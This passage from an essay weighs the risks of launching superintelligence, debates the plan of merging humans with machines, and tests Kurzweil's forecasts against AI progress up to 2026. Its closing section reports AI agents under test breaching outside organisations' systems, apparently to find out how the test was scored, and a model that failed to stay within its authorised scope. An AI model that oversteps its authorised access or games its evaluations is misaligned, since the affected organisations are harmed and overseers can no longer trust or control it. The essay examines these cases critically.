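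People's remaining years vary widely around the average of 40. On the American figures used earlier for escape velocity, a man of 30 has 47.5 years left and a man of 90 has about four. If superintelligence added 20 years to each life, the younger man should accept a risk of up to 30 per cent and the older man up to 83 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, a launch would be good for the older man but bad for the younger, and the same launch would affect both.

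Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many policymakers do, would bring the best date forward for society as a whole.

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life, so society should put the young first. He accepts that this view would favour launching superintelligence considerably later, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they valued even poor-quality time highly. This is good evidence that old people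 want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

### Jones's comparison of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had already studied a similar bargain in which AI mainly makes people richer. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), people's consumption grows at a rate g for as long as they use the AI, but each year of use also carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year is worth the risk if

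g > δ × v(c), where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

Here u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from consuming a little more. The ratio v(c) is therefore the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where economists typically value a year of life at $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

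Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The benefit of 10 per cent exceeds the cost of 6 per cent, so people should start using it. As they get richer, they have more to lose, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Jones uses the standard formula

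u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where ū is a constant and a higher γ means a sharper curve. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c.

With γ = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss from extinction is 12 per cent and they should never start.

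When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, so even infinite wealth is worth only a limited risk. The benefit of longer life is not capped in this way, since each extra year adds a full year's utility. Jones shows the difference in a second model, where using AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start but might also halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Life expectancy would then double from 100 to 200 years.

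| Curvature of utility | 10 per cent growth, same lifespan | 10 per cent growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0 per cent | 57.2 per cent | 93.4 per cent | 95.1 per cent |
| γ = 2 | 4.9 per cent | 29.0 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 30.4 per cent |
| γ = 3 | 1.9 per cent | 26.5 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.9 per cent |

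The entries are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting. Jones's 25 to 30 per cent for a doubled lifespan is far below Bostrom's 97 per cent because Jones assumes much shorter lives and discounts the future. Without discounting, doubling a lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent in either model. For gains that add no years, Jones finds that wealth alone justifies only a small risk if γ is 2 or more, whereas under Bostrom's general condition a life ten times as good would justify a risk of up to 90 per cent.

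Jones also finds that caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because vast numbers of future people would live longer too. This result assumes that AI must be used now or never. If a later generation could build it more safely, that generation's descendants would live longer without anyone taking the greater risk now. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Tom Houlden extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) to include such pauses. After he corrected an error in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases of the extended model.

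### Future people, children and consent

Many critics object that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a well-designed superintelligence could greatly extend life, but he finds the rest of the argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion as the mere result of a calculation. He finds the restriction especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

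Bostrom replied to similar criticism under the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but it could be part of a more complicated view, so it was worth working out what it implies, as he had done for the opposite view in earlier papers. He added that voters and governments care much more about living citizens than about people who might exist in future ages. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

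The critic is right about the difference, though a mild concern for the future would not overturn the simple model. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of their own life, and humanity survives if nobody launches. The highest acceptable risk is then 1,360/(1,400 + F). If F is 40 years, the limit is still 94 per cent, but if F is 10,000 years, it is 12 per cent. If the medicine would add only 20 years of life, valuing humanity's survival at 40 years lowers the limit from 33 to 20 per cent.

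People also care about their families, but Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Häggström objects that this still leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom's argument also leaves out whether a person's family survives her. A grandmother who dies of old age at 85 usually leaves her family behind, whereas a failed launch would kill them all with her, yet Bostrom's model counts her own death the same in both cases.

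The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects most people would think it absurd to ask what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom replied to a related objection on LessWrong that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a favourable result would still not entitle a company to act on it.

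Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept a higher average as a reason to do that.

### If the medicine fails or arrives anyway

The 97 per cent limit assumes that superintelligence will deliver the medicine if it doesn't kill everyone. Whether biology allows such lifespans is uncertain, as the evidence on escape velocity showed. Let s be the chance that the medicine works after a safe launch, and suppose that people otherwise live their usual 40 years. Launching now is then better than never launching if

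(1 − x)(1,400s + 40(1 − s)) > 40

The table gives the resulting limits, with and without Bostrom's medium discount rate.

| Chance that the medicine works | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3 per cent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 77 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

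By the table's figures, people should accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction for a 1 per cent chance of effective medicine if there is no discounting. This supports a critic on LessWrong who complained that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on very slim hopes of immortality. With moderate discounting, doubts about the medicine matter far more, and someone who puts the chance of effective medicine at 10 per cent should refuse any launch with an extinction risk above 7 per cent.

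Another critic argued that Bostrom neglects the chance of long lives without superintelligence. Researchers might slow ageing with ordinary science or narrower AI systems, and people who expected this would have less reason to accept the risk. If the chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence were 20 per cent, the average person could already expect 312 more years of life, and the undiscounted limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 78 per cent.

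Bostrom does consider this possibility, though he does not estimate how likely it is. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for a safer launch, because their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as it now is over less than ten years. In one of his cases, AGI is already available, the starting risk is 80 per cent and people discount the future at 3 per cent a year. The best pause is then 6.3 years at today's death rates, but 18 years if medicine has already cut death rates to the level of healthy 20-year-olds.

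## Whether merged humans could keep pace with AI

Bostrom treats the danger from superintelligence as a risk that people might accept in order to live longer. Many supporters of merging with machines think it would also reduce that danger, because merged humans would not have to compete against the machines.

### The case for joining the machines

Elon Musk is the best-known supporter of this idea. According to Forbes' *Human 2.0*, he has suggested that merging with computers is the only way to stop them from overtaking people, and said this scenario "seems like probably the best". He calls the result symbiosis, a biological term for two species living in close partnership.

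Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better for people and AI to form a single team. He guessed that people would otherwise serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

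The argument depends on merged people and AI wanting the same things, and Altman does not explain why they would. Humans are all one species and still fight wars with one another. Even if some people merged, a company could still build AI with no human part. Merged people would be safe from that AI only if they could keep up with it.

Altman also uses "merge" loosely. He counts both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot, but a friend is still a separate being with separate aims. He says the merge has begun, citing phones that tell people what to do and social media that determines how they feel. These examples are closer to deference, since the machines gain influence over people without making them more capable.

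Altman and Musk have both kept to the idea. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. When Merge Labs launched in January 2026, with OpenAI among its investors, it said it was thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about Neuralink's first patient, presents Musk as still believing that humans and machines will become one. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* supports them, arguing that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

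A plan that takes decades offers no protection from a machine that arrives sooner. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made this objection to Kurzweil's version of merger by comparing advanced AI to an express train, which nobody can board by standing on the track with a thumb out. As Wood, in *Future Technology*, explains, merger assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Tallinn gave three reasons to doubt this:

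1. Progress could speed up abruptly once computers write software better than people do, whatever the earlier trend looked like.
2. One researcher could find a much better algorithm without warning, as Andrew Wiles surprised mathematicians in 1993 when he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.
3. If the algorithm comes late, computers will by then be far faster than it needs, so the first AI to use it could exceed the human level at once.

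These show that merging would protect people only at some speeds of AI progress, and the people who merge would not control the speed. None of them shows that AI will advance too quickly for people to merge with it, and Wood thought the outcome was wide open.

### How fast the human share shrinks

If the interface arrives in time, the main objection is that the human part of a merged mind would soon hardly matter. Kurzweil accepted much of this in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). Hawking, a physicist, had recommended that people keep up with computers through genetic engineering and direct links between brains and machines. Kurzweil rejected genetic engineering because machines would overtake people before the first engineered children grew up, and because electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons. He welcomed direct links, but thought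 they would keep pace with AI only until about the middle of the century. He credited Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would eventually be "99.999…% nonbiological".

The arithmetic is simple. If the machine part of a mind does r times as much computing as the biological part, the human share of the whole is

1/(1 + r)

The brain stays roughly the same size while r grows. The table starts from the year in which the two parts are equal.

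| Years after the parts are equal | Human share if the machine part doubles every year | Human share if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 5 | 3 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 20 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

If the machine part expands to a million times the brain's capacity, roughly what Kurzweil expects by 2045, the human part would be about one millionth of the whole. Even a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's capacity would shift that share by only ten doublings, as with Kurzweil's dates.

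The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thinks even these figures understate the problem. In *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* (2012), he complained that people who hope to enhance humanity have not noticed how far machines could surpass it. He calculated that a cubic millimetre of sand would process a quintillion (10¹⁸) times as many bits per second as a brain if every atom in it handled one bit and switched in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second (quoted in 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists*, 2012).

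De Garis's calculation is about right. A cubic millimetre of quartz contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, which at that speed would make 8 × 10³⁴ switches a second, compared with his figure of 10¹⁶ for the brain. But nobody knows how to build such a computer. An ordinary computer gives off heat whenever it erases a bit, and at room temperature a grain that erased one bit at every switch would release more than ten times as much power as the world uses. His earlier paper *The Artilect War* concedes that conventional circuits of this kind would explode, and relies on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. His figures describe what the laws of physics might allow, so they are a poor guide to this century. The objection does not depend on them, because twenty doublings are enough to make the human share negligible.

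De Garis also doubts that merging would bring peace. He expects a bitter conflict between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to prevent it. A third group, whom he calls Cyborgs, would add machine parts to their own brains, and some of them hope to end the conflict by turning everyone into such a machine. He predicts that they would make it worse, because opponents would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and a machine and would attack before the Cyborgs became too strong. He forecasts billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in past wars, which is very weak evidence. Still, when he asked his audiences whether humanity should build such machines despite the risk, they usually split between 40 and 60 per cent on each side. These audiences are not a representative sample, but Altman's single team would need to win over many people who do not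 want to join.

### Whether a small part can stay in charge

A merged mind could keep pace with AI in one sense. If a hybrid and an AI have the same hardware, the hybrid has slightly more total computing power because it also has a brain. But it keeps pace by being almost entirely a machine. Whether the person benefits depends on how much influence the brain still has over the machine.

A part's share of a mind's computation is a poor measure of its influence. The hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger, thirst and sleep, makes up less than half a per cent of the human brain, yet much of what people do serves the needs it signals. Supporters of merger can reasonably argue that the biological part of a merged person could likewise choose the goals while the machine part worked out how to reach them.

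For a merger to work, the machine part would have to adopt the brain's goals and keep them as it grew. The hypothalamus, which helps drive hunger, evolved together with the rest of the brain in bodies that had to eat, yet a hunger striker can still override that drive. A machine part would come from a company, with whatever aims its training had given it. Its designers, like those of a separate AI, would have to make a far more capable system do what people want. Connecting the system to a brain might help it learn what the person wants, but would not by itself make it act on what it learned.

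Kurzweil replied to Hawking that machine intelligence derives from human intelligence, since people design it and model it on their own thinking. He believed people could shape it to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are", which is a large condition. A shared origin also does not guarantee shared aims, and AI with no human part has that same origin.

The person would also need time to notice and correct mistakes. Even if the machine part worked a million times as fast as the brain, any steps in a task that had to wait for the brain would limit the hybrid's speed, just as thinking time limits what people gain from a faster brain interface.

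| Steps that wait for the brain | Hybrid's speed compared with an unaided person | Lead of an AI with no human part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 times | About 1,000 times |
| 1 in a million | About 500,000 times | 2 times |
| None | 1 million times | None |

Even a hybrid that consulted its brain once in a million steps would work at half the speed of a rival AI. A person could still choose broad goals at this rate, and the delay wouldn't matter for slow tasks such as planning a garden. But when competing in business or war, hybrids would lose time with every consultation, so those that consulted their brains less would tend to win.

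### How competition could change uploads

Uploading would remove the slow biological part, but Sotala and Yampolskiy collect several reasons to think competition would still change the people who uploaded. Moravec argued that the human mind evolved for a world very different from the inside of a computer. Programs designed for computers would have the advantage there, so uploads could compete only by becoming something very unlike a person. They might also find this hard, since evolution did not make brains easy to modify, whereas engineers have to keep conventional software easy to modify to manage it.

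The economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen if employers could copy good uploaded workers. An upload who agreed to be copied might soon have a thousand copies, while one who refused would remain a single worker. After a few rounds, most uploads would descend from those who were happy to be copied and did not mind being deleted as long as another copy survived, even if nobody had changed their opinion. A nation, a family or a single person could gain an advantage over others in the same way.

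Carl Shulman, another researcher, further argued that if uploads did not regard the loss of one copy as death, firms could create vast numbers of minds when they had work for them and delete them when the work ran out. Such an economy would be somewhat more efficient than one made up of long-lived minds. This is discouraging for anyone who uploads to live for centuries, because competition would favour minds that do not much care whether they live long.

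Uploads might also give up being separate people. Sotala (2012) suggested in *Technology will destroy human nature* that groups who connected their brains could coordinate better than any ordinary humans. Once they could also copy memories, the idea of personal identity might lose its meaning. Bernal had welcomed a similar compound mind, but competition could make even unwilling people join one.

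Criminals could spread some minds by replacing others. An attacker who took over the computer running an uploaded person could replace that person with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the copy might impersonate the victim without anyone noticing. A flaw in widely used software could expose many people to this at once.

These arguments come from reasoning about incentives, since no uploads exist to observe. They also assume that few laws would restrict copying. A society could forbid employers to copy or delete workers, much as societies forbid slavery, but rivals with looser rules would have an advantage over it. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that new values need not be bad, because values already change from one generation to the next.

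### The mindless outsourcers

The most extreme case is Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*. It begins with uploads who can hire separate mental modules, programs that each perform one mental skill:

1. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, because the module is better and cheaper.
2. It hires a language module to put its thoughts into words.
3. It hires an executive module to study its goals and run its life.
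4. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves become like people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy the work but produce less, and over time the others displace them.
5. Eventually the economy consists of modules working together, and perhaps none of these arrangements is conscious.

Bostrom worries that the most productive arrangement might include no conscious minds, which could leave a rich and technically advanced world with nobody to enjoy it. He does not object to machines replacing biological bodies, and he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it is biological or runs on a machine. In a milder version of the scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull tasks, because humour, love and music no longer help anyone compete.

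Bostrom presents this only as a possibility. Modules might work well only in groups that resemble a human mind, in which case competition would preserve something like a person. Play and art might also survive as ways to show off. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow, so it proves that its owner is fit, and witty conversation may do something similar for a human. Bostrom doubts that such displays would last, since advanced minds could hire an auditor to inspect their abilities directly. He is right that neither possibility is safe to rely on, but his own scenario depends just as much on the unanswered question of whether consciousness does any useful work that a process using fewer resources could not do.

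"Outcompete" can mean that the outsourcers take everyone else's resources and the others die out, or that the others survive in the same numbers but become an ever smaller share of the population. If outsourcers started as 1 per cent of the population and grew 5 per cent a year faster than everyone else, they would make up half the population after 94 years and 99 per cent after 188. A non-outsourcer who lived 1,000 years would spend most of that life in a tiny minority. That might still be a good life if the majority respected the minority's property, but Bostrom questions whether the minority could enforce this in the long run.

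Fast copying would also tend to lower incomes. People today are rich by historical standards because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Bostrom points out that uploads could double their numbers in days. If they doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, income per head would fall to 1/2,048 of its starting level within a year. No welfare system could guarantee everyone an income and also allow unlimited copying.

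He considers banning outsourcing but prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that keep their own faculties, so that people would outsource only where it brought the greatest gain. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others. He concludes that, if competition does lead this way, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could prevent it. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance or a superintelligent machine, so people who had merged to avoid being ruled by a machine might still need one to protect them from each other.

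### Merging as a way to make AI safer

Sotala and Yampolskiy list merging among the more promising options for the medium term, along with regulation and ways of confining AI or limiting its goals. For the long term, they prefer AI that learns human values or has a human-like design. Of the enhancements, they favour uploading, because a partly biological mind would still be limited by the brain's slowness. However, they expect AI to eventually outperform uploads at everything, so uploading might give humans more time, but they would still need to make AI safe.

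They also answer part of de Garis's objection. A person might remain recognisably human, with much the same values, if the added part were built on the same principles as the brain and gradually grew into it, but might not if the part worked very differently. The design of the added part therefore matters more than its size, but a human-like design would probably give up some of the advantages that make machines so capable.

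Uploading could help more directly if it came before AGI. A team of researchers could upload themselves and run at, say, 100 times normal speed, which would give them 50 years of working time in six months. They could test changes to their minds on copies and restore the originals if something went wrong. If nobody else had the technology yet, they would not have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. An AI might also learn what people value by examining an upload's brain, while the upload corrected the AI's mistakes.

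The team would still have to wait for any experiment run outside the computer. It would also hold enormous power, and the rest of the world would have to trust it. More modest improvements to human intelligence have a similar drawback, since smarter people would be better both at making AI safe and at building dangerous technology.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. This does not show that merging would fail, and people who had already made the mistake might still want the surgery. But it is a good argument for trying to make AI safe first, because safe AI would protect people whether or not they had an implant, while merging would at best protect those who accepted one. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*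 goes further and says that even a successful merge would cause human extinction. Someone who mainly wants to go on living may not care which species they belong to, but someone who wants to remain human would have to keep refusing to merge while competition made refusal harder and harder.

Sotala and Yampolskiy note that uploads could guard against dangerous AI even if they were not conscious, or were not the same people as the originals. In that case, uploading would protect the people who stayed biological, but the volunteers who had uploaded themselves to provide that protection would be dead.

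## How the scenarios compare with the AI that was built

Merging with machines makes sense as a plan only if AI develops in a particular way. Kurzweil's version, set out in 2005, assumes that engineers will learn to build minds by studying the brain, that AI will match people by 2029, and that human brains will then improve along with it. It also assumes that AI will share human values and that nobody will hold up its progress. In 2005, no AI system could reliably write a page of sensible prose. By late 2026, there is enough evidence to test all five assumptions.

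### The brain as the template

Kurzweil's 2029 date assumed that reverse-engineering the brain would supply "the software of intelligence", a phrase AI Impacts quotes from his 2005 book. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he had compared this work to the Human Genome Project, in which biologists collected raw data and then had to interpret it. By his count, researchers in 2005 had impressive models of only a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. But he told the German magazine Computerwoche that accurate simulations of every region by the late 2020s were "a conservative expectation". Two decades later, scientists had mapped one cubic millimetre of the human brain.

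Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, came from a different kind of work. Their developers start with a network of adjustable numbers and a huge quantity of text:

1. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next.
2. A program looks up what the author actually wrote and charges the network a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth costs 3.
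3. The program adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.
4. It repeats this across trillions of words.
5. Developers then train the network further, using people's ratings of its answers and problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code.

Building a language model doesn't require scanning a brain, and the model learns very differently from a person. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. If a child hears 100 million words by the age of 13, Llama 3 was trained on about as many words as 110,000 children hear by that age.

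Kurzweil (2007) also made a weaker claim that has held up better, which was that brain research would provide "tips". He recalled that Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT who had doubted this, told him that findings about the visual cortex had greatly improved Poggio's own computer models. The neural network itself began as a rough sketch of how brain cells work. But engineers could use such tips without the detailed model of the whole brain that Kurzweil expected them to need.

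The Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) thinks the design of the software mattered less than how researchers worked. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, he credits the progress to shared data, shared code and open contests with public rankings, which let anyone copy a good idea within days and try to beat it. He believes other methods would have improved in much the same way if neural networks had not won an image-recognition contest in 2012. His account explains the decade before ChatGPT well but the years since less well, because the leading companies now keep much of their data and code secret and still advance quickly.

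Kurzweil was right about the importance of computing power. Donoho estimates that the world now has perhaps 10,000 times as much as when smartphones appeared, and training AI on trillions of words would have been impossible without that increase.

Yudkowsky (2008) argued that building a new mind would be easier than improving an old one. In his analogy, which Sotala and Yampolskiy retell, engineers would find it much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it healthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply with another analogy, in which someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design a new one that stays up.

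Yudkowsky was right that a new machine would come before an upgraded brain. But unlike the designers of a 747, who understand lift, the developers of language models found a training method that works and still understand little of what the network has learned. In that respect they resemble the person copying a house, although they copied human writing rather than the brains that produced it.

Merger is harder to achieve because AI was trained on text rather than built from a complete model of the brain. With such a model, engineers would have known which neurons to connect and what signals to send them, so the same research would have produced both AI and the interface. Instead, the interface still has to be invented.

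### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's predicted date has held up much better than his predicted method. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he gave 2029 as the date for a working artificial brain and named emotional intelligence as the area where people still had an edge. That edge has since narrowed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, though persuading people is only one part of understanding them.

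METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, in the hours a skilled person would need. Its earlier figure below comes from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later one from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The puzzle scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

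| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's task length | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | About 5 per cent (July 2025) | 97.6 per cent on a corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve | 0.5 per cent (March 2026) | 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

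METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. The last score also depends on the supporting software. The same model reached 99.9 per cent with features that OpenAI had designed.

AI does worse on loosely defined tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

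Whether AI reaches the human level by 2029 will depend partly on the definition. Kurzweil has bet that a computer will by then pass a Turing test that includes two-hour interviews. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, but they chatted for only five minutes. In a Guardian interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, Kurzweil said the best humans might stay ahead for a few more years in skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, so an AI that trailed them in 2029 would not count against him.

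He also told Observer that experts now agree with him. He said that when he first gave the date, Stanford held a conference where most of the several hundred experts thought human-level AI would take a century. Opinion has moved towards him, but the forecasts are still about two decades apart. The table uses OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

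| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

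The institute defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave an 80 per cent chance of reaching this before 2100 and a roughly 40 per cent chance of reaching it by 2050. They may be too cautious, since the institute said in another 2026 report that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

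Surveys can also lean the other way, because people who think AGI is a serious possibility are more likely to answer questions about it. Fisher and Severini note that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on polls with a response rate of 31 per cent, and that about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. Even so, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is respectable for one made more than 25 years ago, and the test results make it look better than it did in 2022.

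### Whether interfaces can arrive in time

In Kurzweil's timetable, AI reaches human level before nanobots first link a brain to the cloud. His scenario depends on a short gap between the two, because otherwise people will spend years beside superior machines they cannot merge with.

The gap between AI and brain implants has widened since 2022. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about eight times in the three years to early 2026. Neuralink operated on its first patient in that period, but the number of electrodes in its implant has not increased. Kurzweil told Observer that computing that once filled a building now fits in a pocket, and he expects it to fit in a blood cell soon. But the hardware that runs the strongest AI has grown larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the biggest site at about 946 megawatts, roughly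 the power used by 47 million human brains.

Another reason to expect AI first is that an interface that made someone much more intelligent would have to connect the brain to a machine that could do useful thinking. The LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argues that such a machine would already be a superintelligence without the brain. This is a strong objection to any plan in which people merge before superintelligence exists. It does not apply to an interface that links people to one another or repairs a failing memory, but neither would produce Kurzweil's millionfold gain.

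Uploading is likely to come later than AGI for a different reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an emulation may have to reproduce a brain in fine detail, which takes enormous computing power, while AGI designers can choose methods that run efficiently on existing machines. Language models support this point, since they converse fluently although nobody can yet emulate a worm.

| What comes first | What would make it likely | What it would mean for merger |
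|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | AGI around 2050, and brain links by the 2040s as Martins and colleagues hoped | People could grow more capable as AI does |
| Uploading | Very cheap brain mapping and a long delay in AI | Uploads could help to design AGI |
| AGI | Anything close to the present pace | People could merge only with machines that already surpass them |

Kurzweil's forecasts are therefore hard to reconcile. If AGI arrives in 2029, as he predicts, engineers have about three years to turn a device that controls a cursor into a link between minds and machines. Merger has the best chance of keeping up with AI if the cautious experts are right about AGI, which would make his date two decades too early.

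His best reply is that AGI would invent the interface. AGI might well design better electrodes or work out how neurons represent ideas, but surgeons would still have to test the device in people and watch for damage over several years. Whoever controlled the AGI would also decide whether to build the device. People would then depend on a more capable machine to raise them to its level, which is a form of deference.

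### Whether AI will share human values

Kurzweil told Observer that AI "is evolving from within us" and will reflect human values, knowledge and beliefs. In the interview that PC Gamer quotes, he said that AI was "going inside ourselves", so there would be no contest between people and machines. He was more cautious in 2005 when, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought it might not yet be feasible to devise a strategy that guaranteed safe AGI. He thought the best course was to foster good values in society and hope that machines closely tied to it would adopt them.

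The way companies train AI gives his claim some support. A language model learns from billions of pages in which people explain and argue about what they care about, and it can usually give reasons why a promise matters or an action would be cruel. Developers then reward answers that people rate as helpful and honest. A system trained this way is far more familiar with human concerns than the alien calculating machine that early writers on AI risk often imagined.

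But a person can understand an opponent's values perfectly and still reject them, and Sotala and Yampolskiy see no reason why AI should be different. They add that a system with the wrong goals might behave well until its training ended. Human writing also contains plenty of fraud and cruelty. Developers who later reward a system for completing tasks may teach it to cut corners, whatever it learned from books.

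In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). OpenAI then shelved the public release of a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

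These cases do not show that AI is hostile to people. The companies had asked the agents to attack something, and in Anthropic's case the test set-up was partly to blame. Kurzweil could even say that the agents behaved like people, since a student might also break into the examiner's office to see the marking scheme. His claim that AI reflects human values would then stand, but it would no longer be reassuring, because people who want to live for centuries need machines that respect limits when nobody is watching. The cases are good evidence that training on human writing does not ensure this.

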